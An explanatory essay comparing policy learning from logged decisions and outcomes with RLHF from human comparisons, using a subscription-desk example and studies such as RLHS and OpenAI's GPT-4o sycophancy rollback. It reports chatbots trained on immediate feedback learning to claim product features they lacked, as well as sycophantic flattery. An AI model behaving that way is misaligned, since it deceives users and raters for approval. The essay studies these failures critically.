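# Learning policies from logged decisions and their outcomes versus from human feedback

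## What a decision log records and what human feedback records

A computer system that chooses actions, such as which reply to send or which product to show, can learn from a stored record of past decisions and what followed them. It can also learn from people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers in web advertising have worked with stored records since at least 2010, when *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* reported experiments on a real advertising dataset. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert writes that learning from judgements became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the method in the title, usually shortened to RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to raise a number called the reward.

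Both methods learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For example, when a customer writes to a subscription company to cancel, the support desk can reply with or without a discount. Six months later, the customer either is or isn't still subscribed. One possible policy is to offer the discount with probability 0.2, and reply without it with probability 0.8, when a customer complains about the price.

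### One record of each kind

A decision log is a stored record of situations, the action taken in each, and what followed. One line of the desk's log might contain:

- **Situation:** a subscriber of 26 months, paying $15 a month, who signed in twice last month, says the service costs too much and asks to cancel.
- **Action:** a reply offering 30% off for three months.
- **Propensity:** 0.2.
- **Outcome:** still subscribed six months later.

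The propensity is the probability with which the desk's policy at the time chose the action it took. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call whatever made the recorded decisions the logging policy. A logging policy can be a team of people or a program. Each record in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) contains the context, action, reward and propensity. Swaminathan and Joachims use the same four parts, except that they store a loss (lower is better) instead of a reward.

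Somebody has to turn an outcome such as "still subscribed" into a number before it can serve as a reward, and that choice can change whether a discount looks worthwhile. The company could count 1 for a customer who stays and 0 for one who leaves, in which case the discount is better if it raises retention at all. It could instead count six months of payments, which come to $90 from a customer who stays without the discount and $76.50 from one who stays with it. If leavers pay nothing, the discount then pays for itself only where the share of customers who would stay without it is below 85% of the share who would stay with it.

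Real logs resemble the invented one. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published a log from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion shop, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. It covers seven days in late November 2019. Each row has user features (age, gender and past clicks, in hashed form), the item on display, whether the user clicked, and the probability of that item appearing in its position. The shop alternated at random between two logging policies. One picked items uniformly at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, an algorithm that favours items likely to draw clicks while still trying the rest. In the campaign covering all items, the uniform policy produced about 1.4 million rows with a click rate of 0.35%, and Thompson sampling produced about 12.2 million with a click rate of 0.50%. That campaign had 80 items, so each row has a result for one item and none for the other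 79.

Propensities are easy to store when a decision is made but hard to reconstruct later. As late as 2016, *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* presented its display advertising log as the first public dataset of this kind with accurate propensities. Without recorded propensities, one has to estimate them. Suppose the desk's software offered the discount to every customer on Monday and to no customer on Tuesday. The propensities are strictly 1 and 0, but *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* treats such a log as though the software had tossed a fair coin. This is reasonable if equal numbers of customers wrote in on the two days and Monday's customers were like Tuesday's, but not if a price rise took effect on the Monday.

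The commonest record of human feedback has a different shape:

- **Situation:** the same message from the same customer.
- **Reply A:** an apology and an offer of 30% off for three months.
- **Reply B:** a confirmation that the subscription has ended, with the last day of access.
- **Choice:** the rater prefers B.

A rater's choice between two replies records no outcome, and neither reply has to have reached a customer. The record usually has no propensity either, although whoever generated the replies may know it. Raters can also give feedback in other forms. Lambert describes scores from 1 to 5 for a single reply, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers then reduced to a plain A-or-B choice for training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies comparisons on the grounds that people often find it easier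 to say which of two things is better than to score one, and do it more reliably.

### How RLHF turns comparisons into a policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to answer requests by imitating examples. This model serves as the reference policy. Developers collect comparisons of replies and use them to fit a reward model, which can score behaviour nobody has yet scored. They then train the policy to score well on the reward model. The reward model is commonly another language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of text.

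The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of reply A in situation x. Then

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving 0.5. If the reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance of a rater choosing B is 0.69. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A rater who picks B adds 0.37 to that loss. A rater who picks A adds 1.17, and pushes the two scores together much harder than a rater who picks B pushes them apart. If a hundred raters saw this pair and 69 chose B, the best-fitting difference would be ln(69/31), which is also 0.80.

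Next comes the policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a reply from the new policy π, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from the reference policy π_ref. The number β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end up far from anything the raters judged.

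For a fixed reward model, this objective has an exact solution: multiply the reference probability of each reply by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible replies and the reference policy sends B with probability 0.3, so the odds of B against A are 0.43. With β = 0.5, the score difference of 0.8 multiplies those odds by e^1.6, or 4.95, and the new policy sends B with probability 0.68. With the same comparisons, that probability is only 0.39 if β = 2 and more than 0.99 if β = 0.1. A language model has too many possible replies to rescale over all of them, so training approximates the solution by sampling replies from the policy, scoring them and adjusting the policy.

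To train InstructGPT, the model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and then reinforcement learning on about 31,000. This recipe was standard around the end of 2022. As of September 2026, Lambert describes RLHF as one of several components in a process with many rounds, where language models now do much of the comparing that people used to do and training on automatically checked answers has become a separate stage.

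### The constant that comparisons leave open

Only the difference between two scores enters the Bradley-Terry formula. Add any number c(x) to the score of every reply in situation x, and

σ((r(x, B) + c(x)) − (r(x, A) + c(x))) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)).

Adding c(x) to the scores changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss. For our customer, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 fit the data exactly as well as −6.8 and −7.6. The value of c(x) can differ for each customer because raters never compare replies to different customers.

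Adding c(x) to the reward doesn't affect the choice of reply, because the factor e^(c(x)/β) multiplies every reply's probability equally and cancels in the rescaling. But it does affect estimates of how well the desk is doing. Chen and colleagues point out that two reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well can assign different average rewards to the same policy, with a gap equal to the average of c(x). They subtract the average reward that some fixed policy would earn, which cancels this gap. The result measures how much a policy improves on the fixed one rather than its own average reward.

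A decision log records how often an outcome occurs. It might show that 5% of customers who ask to cancel because they are moving abroad are still subscribed after six months, compared with 50% of those who complain about the price. Comparisons in this format could not recover these two figures, however many were collected.

Under Bradley-Terry, the size of a score difference measures how predictably raters choose, not how much the choice matters. If 99 raters in 100 prefer the reply that spells the customer's name correctly, the fitted difference is about 4.6, nearly six times the difference between A and B above, even though the spelling may not affect whether any customer stays.

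### Two questions that people often merge

A decision log records the consequences of decisions, while human feedback records people's judgements. Either kind of data can be collected before the system starts learning or while it learns.

Offline learning uses a fixed dataset and tries no new actions during training. Chen and colleagues add that the dataset may come from several logging policies, which may be unknown. In online learning, the current policy acts and its new actions are scored, so it has to balance trying unfamiliar actions against repeating those that have done well. Neither definition specifies where the scores come from, and both kinds of learning have been done with scores from outcomes and with scores from human feedback.

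| | Fixed data (offline) | Fresh data (online) |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal is a consequence** | The desk trains a new discount policy on last year's log. LinkedIn's notification policy is a real case. | The desk tries replies on new customers and updates as results arrive. A language model attempts maths problems and a program checks the answers. |
| **Signal is a judgement** | The desk trains on a file of comparisons that raters made last year. | Raters compare replies that the current policy has just written, and their choices feed the next round. |

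The LinkedIn case comes from Stanford's lecture slides *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*. The task was to decide when to send users a notification, and the measures were weekly active users, the number of notifications and the click rate. The same slides give an early example of learning from fresh judgements, in which Christiano and colleagues (2017) learned a reward from 900 human comparisons during online reinforcement learning. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 learned from fresh consequences. Lambert describes how its developers ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers until its results stopped improving. Chen and colleagues describe learning from fixed judgements (offline RLHF), including a way to fit a policy directly to stored comparisons.

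There is also a theoretical reason to keep the questions apart. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses OPAC, an offline algorithm that learns from whole sequences of decisions. The paper adapts OPAC to learn from preferences between two sequences by changing only the loss that fits the reward model. The bound on the resulting policy's error still shrinks with the square root of the number of records, and still grows when coverage is poor, meaning the data contain few of the actions a good policy would take. Preferences add two constants that describe the comparison model. The result is theoretical and assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it suggests that the difficulty of learning from old data has little to do with whether the data are outcomes or opinions.

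Ordinary RLHF does not fit neatly into the table. The policy writes new replies at every step and the reward model scores them, but the human comparisons may be a year old. Chen and colleagues reserve "online RLHF" for procedures that keep collecting comparisons, whereas Lambert applies "online" to the optimisation. Some arrangements fall in between, as when Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models, released in 2023, in 14 stages.

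### Clicks, thumbs, accepted code and returned parcels

The mathematics of learning from logs is the same whatever the reward stands for. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the same symbol for a patient's remission and a click on an advertisement. Swaminathan and Joachims give the number of articles a user read as an example of feedback, then interpret the recorded loss as a sign of the user's satisfaction, an easily missed step from what the user did to what the user thought. The distinction between an outcome and a judgement therefore has to depend on how the number was produced. An outcome is something that happened after a decision and was measured without asking anyone to rate the decision. Human feedback is a person's judgement of a behaviour, in the form of a rating, a comparison or a correction.

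A click is an outcome by that definition, because the user clicked to see the page and nobody asked for an opinion. It is weak evidence of the page's value, though, since the user decided from a picture or headline before seeing the page. A shop that cares about purchases but measures clicks is using them as a surrogate, an early measurement in place of a later result.

A thumbs-up is a judgement rather than an outcome, because the button exists to collect ratings. This is true even when the rating comes from the customer and is stored in the same database row as the propensity. It would also be true if the customer pressed the button six months later, knowing fully how things had turned out.

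Accepted code suggestions are the hardest of these to classify. A programmer reads a few lines proposed by an assistant and presses a key to keep them. Acceptance is an outcome, because nobody asked for a rating and the programmer pressed the key to get the code. But the programmer quite possibly hadn't run the code yet, so acceptance is hardly better evidence that it works than a rater's opinion. It seems best to count acceptance as an outcome of the decision to show the suggestion, but not as an outcome for the quality of the code. Suitable outcomes for quality would be whether the tests passed or whether the lines were still there a month later.

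A returned purchase is a consequence, and a fairly informative one, because the customer has had the goods in hand and gone to some trouble to send them back. Ticking "poor quality" on the return form is a judgement. The two don't always match, since a customer may return a coat they like because it is too small.

Nearly all of these outcomes depend on people's choices, including the desk's own, since a customer decides to stay subscribed or forgets to cancel. These choices differ from feedback because the person was acting for their own purposes, not assessing the system.

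The format of a record does not determine whether it contains human feedback or an outcome. A decision log can record a thumbs-up along with the situation, action and propensity. Preference data can also record outcomes, as in the mathematics data Lambert describes, where the preferred answer is the correct one and no rater is involved. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such pairs gives a reward model based on outcomes.

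### What each record lacks

With two possible replies to each customer, ten thousand lines of the desk's log contain only half of the twenty thousand possible outcomes, because a log can never contain both outcomes for the same customer at the same moment. The log also covers the two replies unevenly. If the desk offered the discount with probability 0.2 throughout, only about 2,000 lines show what followed an offer. Swaminathan and Joachims call such data biased and incomplete for these reasons. They also note that where the logging policy never tried some action, it is easy to construct cases in which learning stays suboptimal however long the log grows. For example, a desk that has never offered to pause a subscription has no outcomes for pausing.

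Comparisons avoid both gaps. The rater compares two replies to the same customer, and one of them can be an offer to pause that the company has not yet made to anyone. Raters can also judge qualities that no outcome field records. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different language models, and asks which is better. No later outcome would settle that question. For the desk, such a quality might be whether the reply was frank about the price going back up after three months.

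A comparison records that a rater chose reply B over reply A, which is evidence about what raters prefer to read. It doesn't record whether any customer stayed or left, how often customers stay after either reply, or whether this customer could ever have been persuaded.

A decision log accumulates as a by-product of running the desk, though each entry in this one takes six months to complete. Human comparisons are available as soon as somebody pays for them. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, fairly small for the trade, with deliveries over six weeks and an expectation that the buyer will discard much of the early material.

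## Human feedback as a judgement made before the consequences

A rater takes a minute or two to compare two replies to a cancelling customer, before anyone knows how the customer's next six months will go. If the instructions ask which reply is more helpful, the rater has to guess how those months will go, because the answer partly depends on them. RLHF has worked this way from the start. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that Christiano and colleagues collected quick comparisons with little context in 2017. InstructGPT's developers likewise relied on short judgements of text and did not measure what happened when somebody acted on it.

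The rater's guess about the consequences often doesn't matter. A rater can prefer the reply that spells the customer's name correctly without predicting what will happen next. The guess matters when the reply is also the rater's main evidence about the future. If a reply offers 30% off for three months and leaves out that the price then returns to $15, the rater may well expect the customer to keep paying less and score the reply accordingly. A system that learns from such scores can raise its reward by making the future look better to the rater, which is usually easier than improving the actual outcome.

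*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people routinely judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will probably end. They may prefer one partial sequence of actions to another with the same immediate reward because they expect the first to continue well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists raters' ability to recognise good performance among the strong assumptions behind RLHF. When a reply's value lies in its effects, raters have to recognise that value before the effects occur.

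### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turn this argument into two definitions. A user talks to an AI system until time k and then acts on what they heard. The user's utility is

U = sum over t from k to k + N of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, r is how much the user values the result, and N is how far ahead the sum runs. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later results less weight. Write EU(s, z) for the expected utility when the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. Then:

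- **Foresight value** is the average of EU(s, z) when the user's own beliefs supply the probabilities of s.
- **Hindsight value** is the average of EU(s, z) when a world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens in the world, supplies the probabilities of s.

The system's words change the user's state of mind z, which includes the user's beliefs, so the words can raise the foresight value without changing anything in the world. They can't change the world model's probabilities, provided whoever runs the model leaves the conversation out of its input. Both definitions still include z in EU because the conversation also affects what the user does next, so a reply that talks someone into a bad purchase has a low hindsight value.

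Suppose our customer gets $12 of value from the service each month. She gains $1.50 a month at the discounted price of $10.50 and loses $3 a month at the full price of $15. A vague reply offers the discount without saying what happens afterwards. She thinks it 80% likely that the lower price will last, accepts, and doesn't check her bills. Ignoring the discount factor, the foresight value over six months is 0.8 × $9 + 0.2 × (−$4.50), or $6.30. The price does go back up after three months, so the hindsight value is −$4.50. If a frank reply mentions the increase, she takes the three cheap months and then leaves, so the foresight and hindsight values are both $4.50. A rater who shares the customer's beliefs will prefer the vague reply.

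The vague reply would also look better in the company's log, since it leaves her subscribed after six months and the frank one doesn't. Hindsight corrects the rater's forecast, but somebody still has to decide whose interests the outcome should measure, and Liang and colleagues measure the user's.

The hindsight value is also still a forecast, made by a forecaster that the reply cannot influence. A logged outcome, by contrast, is what happened to one actual customer.

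Liang and colleagues also prove that raters who see more of what followed make comparisons closer to those of a rater who sees everything. If the reward per period lies between r_min and r_max, stopping after N periods misstates the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With monthly rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 when N = 0, which the paper equates with ordinary RLHF. It falls to 4.8 after six months and 0.7 after two years. These are worst cases, and the result for comparisons assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. But they suggest that six months of outcomes may be too little to rank two policies for customers who might subscribe for years.

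### Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to give advice in three invented settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and a platform for online courses. A customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight other features, and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer has to ask the chatbot about the features, and the chatbot has the full list, with some entries unspecified.

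A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the customers and raters. In each simulated case it talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. Under immediate feedback, it chose the shop from the conversations alone. Under partial hindsight, it first learned whether the item it had bought met the requirement. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and a separate test set of 1,200 cases.

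The researchers scored utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that fails the requirement. For a suitable item, they divided the lowest price of any suitable item by the price the customer paid, so the best possible score is 1.

In the marketplace setting, reinforcement learning on immediate feedback gave the chatbot Llama-2-7B an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. Training with partial hindsight gave a lower rating, 0.41, but a utility of 0.18. Fitting the policy directly to stored immediate comparisons, without generating new replies, did less harm than reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, with a utility of −0.51. This is plausibly because a policy that keeps generating and scoring new replies has more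 chances to find ones that the reward model overrates. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) by Liang, Hu and colleagues, measured how training on immediate feedback changed what Llama-3-8B claimed about the cheapest item on offer. When the chatbot had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the item had the feature in 84.5% of replies, up from 20.9% before training. When the chatbot's own list showed that the feature was missing, it still made the claim in 67.9% of replies, up from 11.8%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had weakened the link between its beliefs and its claims more than it had confused its beliefs. Models have learned to mislead raters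 in other cases too.

The test with real people had 200 participants and compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one version and ten used the other. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers that the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. Regret is the rate at which buyers returned items.

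| Training of the chatbot | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first column would have had a slight reason to choose the worse chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between an individual's first rating and utility. With the other chatbot, more satisfied customers tended to have made better purchases.

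### The limits of simulated outcomes

The customers were simulated, and none of the outcomes used in training came from a log. The "outcome" of a purchase was a fact already in the chatbot's own list of features during the conversation. Real televisions may arrive late, break, or turn out to be too big for the room, and people return some for reasons unrelated to the advice. The experiment is good evidence that ratings improve when the rater learns a relevant fact that the conversation had obscured. It can't show how well the method works when outcomes are delayed, affected by luck or missing, and it doesn't compare the method with training a chatbot on logged purchases.

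Errors in the world model reduced utility only modestly. When the researchers replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the much smaller Llama-2-7B as the world model, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12. However, the model's prediction task was easy. For the subscription desk, a world model would have to predict which customers stay and whether they are later glad they did, and the obvious way to build one is to fit it to a decision log.

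The raters in training were also simulated, under both kinds of feedback. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated raters with people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The language model chose the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but a model that agreed with majorities only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts. The participants in the main study earned $1.10 for about five minutes, spent none of their own money, and learned the consequences of their choices on the next screen.

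Partial hindsight leaves a gap like those in decision logs, because it covers only the item the customer bought. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. Option C cost $584, but its listing had no information about the racks. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that A and C had adjustable racks. The one trained with partial hindsight presented A as the only suitable option and never mentioned B, so the customer bought A, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. A rater who learns that A met the requirement has no reason to mark the chatbot down for hiding B.

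### Comparisons by a judge who knows the outcome

A model can learn the wrong probabilities even from data supplied by a rater with perfect hindsight. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube past an object it should not touch. A language model reads a description of the layout and the push, then gives a probability to each of 12 results. Each result specifies where the cube ends up, whether it touched the object and whether it fell. The result also depends on friction, control delay and a small error in the stated distance. The researchers simulated all 80 combinations of these factors for every layout and push, so they knew the true probabilities. Before the model was trained on any comparisons, its estimate of the chance of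 a hazard was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for layouts it had not seen.

They then trained the model further on comparisons from a judge that made no mistakes. For each comparison, the simulator produced an actual result, and the judge picked whichever of two candidate results was closer to it. The training objective was Bradley-Terry with the logarithm of the model's own probability as the score, so the predicted chance that result w beats result l was p(w) / (p(w) + p(l)). In two runs with 64 comparisons per condition, the probability the model assigned to results that occurred in none of the 80 simulations rose from 0.8% to 39.0% and 43.1%.

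The subscription desk gives a small version of the problem. Half of the customers who complain about the price are still subscribed after six months. Suppose the other half leave at once and nobody ever leaves after three months. A judge who knows what each customer did compares the descriptions "stayed 0 months", "stayed 3 months" and "stayed 6 months", and picks the nearer one:

- **0 against 6:** each wins for half of the customers.
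- **0 against 3:** 0 wins for those who left at once. For those who stayed six months, 3 wins because it is three months off instead of six.
- **3 against 6:** 6 wins for those who stayed, and 3 wins for those who left at once.

Each pair of descriptions splits evenly, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives each of the three a probability of one third. One of them describes something that never happens, but it still gets a third of the probability even though every comparison was correct. This is because a description can win a comparison by being closer to the truth than the other one, even if it is never true.

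Outcome supervision avoids the problem because it raises the probability of the result that occurred, so the best fit matches the observed frequencies, which here are a half, zero and a half. In the robot experiment, outcome supervision left only 0.4% of the probability on results that never occurred.

The comparisons contained enough information to get this right. When Shi and colleagues trained on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's rule, the misplaced probability stayed at 0.5% and 0.6%. At the desk, "0 months" beats "3 months" only when the customer left at once, so a win rate of one half means that half of the customers did so. "6 months" beats "3 months" only when the customer stayed, which accounts for the other half and leaves no probability for three months. This method requires knowing the judge's rule exactly, and nobody has such a rule for human raters.

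More comparisons don't help a plain Bradley-Terry fit. Before training, the researchers calculated that the best possible fit would put 37.9% of the probability on results that never occur. The trained fit put 33.1% on them with 16 comparisons per condition, and between 37.8% and 43.1% with 64 or more.

The practical harm depended on how the researchers used the probabilities. They had let the original model push if it put the chance of a hazard at 23% or less. With the same threshold, the retrained model wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, compared with 1.7% before. Raising the threshold removed the loss, but choosing the new value requires the true probabilities that comparisons were supposed to replace. The retrained model put nearly half of the misplaced probability on physically impossible results, such as a cube that fell off the table and came to rest on it. When the researchers removed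 those results and retrained the model, it still put about 29 percentage points of probability on results that never occurred, but the average loss in utility fell below one percentage point per decision.

The result comes from one small language model, one simulated task and one artificial judge, and the training lacked RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy. Ordinary RLHF also doesn't treat its scores as probabilities of events, but the result matters for anyone who does, such as a desk that tried to estimate retention rates from preference scores.

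### Immediate approval and later effects among real users

Studies that followed real people for weeks have also found that immediate approval and later effects can differ, though less dramatically than in the simulated shops. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with people who had the neutral AI, those with the affirming AI consistently found the conversations more helpful but reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

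That difference is small and comes from a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. It is relevant to RLHF because in a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. Training on comparisons like these would move a policy towards the style with the worse three-week result.

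*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar split within a single session. After talking to a sycophantic model, people rated its responses as better and trusted it more, but said they were less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed. These were stated intentions, so some people may still have apologised.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured later outcomes in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing personal questions with OpenAI's model GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. Well-being counts as an outcome here even though participants reported it themselves, because they were not rating the advice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts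 of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points compared with one that avoided it. This benefit shrank with repetition, and the AI did not improve users' psychosocial health over a month.

Asking raters to review their choices would probably not close this gap. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Raters who don't notice that a choice has been reversed are unlikely to correct a poor one, unless they have learned something new since making it.

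### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people had access to. It began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

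OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

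Adding a new signal can make training favour flattery even if the old signal stays in place. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the two weights add up to 1, the candid reply has the higher total only while the thumbs signal has a weight below 0.4. Above that, training favours the flattering reply. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published neither its weights nor an experiment that isolated the thumbs data. It did say that the data had probably amplified the shift.

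OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its fixed evaluation sets generally gave good results, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else. The measures in that test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so much of the evidence for the update came from the same kind of immediate reaction that had helped cause the fault. The test correctly indicated that users liked the new version, but this didn't reveal the sycophancy.

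Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account, it added that it would block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, relying on qualitative evidence if necessary.

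### The case for human judgement

The warning that OpenAI overruled was also human feedback. The testers were experienced model designers who spent a long time with each new version and knew the company's written description of how its models should behave, whereas a user who presses a thumbs-up button is reacting to one reply. Both make their judgements before the consequences, but the testers noticed a quality that no existing metric recorded. The case against immediate ratings therefore doesn't extend to all human judgement.

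Raters can judge replies that the desk has never sent, so they can reject a bad one before any customer receives it. If a draft tells customers to phone twice before the desk will process a cancellation, a rater can reject it just by reading it. Liang and colleagues simulated their outcomes partly because exposing real people to real consequences is practically and ethically difficult.

The desk could also collect comparisons every week and revise its policy 26 times before the first six-month outcome arrived. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* attributes the spread of RLHF to this kind of convenience, because developers can add it to other kinds of training at moderate cost and it makes a raw language model much more usable.

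Raters tend to imagine what might have happened, which makes them vulnerable to optimistic replies but also lets them allow for luck. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes people preferring a decision that would have gone well in most plausible circumstances to one that happened to produce a higher reward. If the desk sends a clear, courteous reply to a customer who is moving abroad, and the customer leaves, the log records a 0, but a sensible rater can see that no reply would have kept them.

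A judge can also reject a success that the system achieved by bad means. The vague discount reply kept its customer for six months and would count as a 1 in the log, but a rater who knows the pricing can refuse to approve it. In mathematics, process supervision similarly gives feedback on every step of a solution, while outcome supervision checks only the final answer. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Lightman and colleagues in which process supervision did better on mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning on checked final answers has since become a standard method, as with DeepSeek R1, but it gives a sound derivation the same reward as one with two errors that cancel out.

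However, the rater can't judge the means without knowing what they were. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* points out that both reward models and process supervision work from text the model produced. A rater who reads the vague reply can object to it only if they already know from another source that the price goes back up after three months.

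## Which outcomes can be recorded, and what models have learned from them

The subscription company can record whether a customer is still paying after six months, but not whether the customer is happy with the subscription, so it uses retention as a proxy. Clicks are used as a proxy for purchases in the same way. Most recorded outcomes are proxies, and a policy can learn much more from some than from others.

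### Five tests for an outcome signal

The value of a recorded outcome for training a policy depends mostly on how close it is to the real goal, how soon it arrives, how often it occurs, how noisy it is, and how easily the policy can influence the measurement.

How closely a recorded outcome matches a goal depends on whose goal it is. Retention is close to what the company wants but less close to what the customer wants. For example, the vague discount reply kept a customer who would have been better off leaving.

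A delay before outcomes are known limits how quickly a policy can correct its mistakes. A support desk that learns from six-month customer retention can only evaluate replies that are at least six months old.

Rare outcomes require a lot of data. Suppose 3% of the people who see an advertisement click on it and 0.1% buy the product, and a new text raises both rates by a tenth. For the difference between the old and new texts to reach twice its standard error, each text needs about 27,000 views if the company counts clicks, and about 840,000 if it counts purchases.

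Common outcomes can also be noisy, because they depend on much besides the decision. If 50% of cancelling customers stay after one reply and 55% stay after another, the desk has to send each reply to about 800 customers before the difference reaches twice its standard error. With 1,000 cancellation requests a month, it could test about fifteen replies a year.

Finally, a policy may be able to change a measurement without changing what it is meant to measure. For example, a desk that also controls the website can raise retention by hiding the cancellation page.

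The ratings below are rough and assume a typical use of each signal. The goal it stands for is in brackets.

| Signal | Closeness | Delay | Frequency | Noise | Can the policy influence the measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (sales) | Low: people click before they see the product | Seconds | A few per hundred views | High for one view, low over many thousands | Easily: a misleading headline earns the click |
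| Purchases (satisfied buyers) | Fairly high, if few buyers return the goods | Minutes to weeks | Rare | High, because there are few of them | Fairly easily: false claims sell goods, though returns expose some of them |
| Retention (a service worth its price) | Medium: some customers forget to cancel | Months | Once per customer | High: people move house or lose their jobs | Fairly easily, by obstructing cancellation |
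| Loan repayment (sound lending) | High for the lender | Months to years | Once per loan, never for refused applicants | High: borrowers fall ill or lose work | With difficulty, unless it can postpone payments |
| Patient survival (health) | High, but leaves out quality of life | Days to years | Once per patient | High: some patients are far more ill than others | With difficulty, unless it chooses whom to treat |
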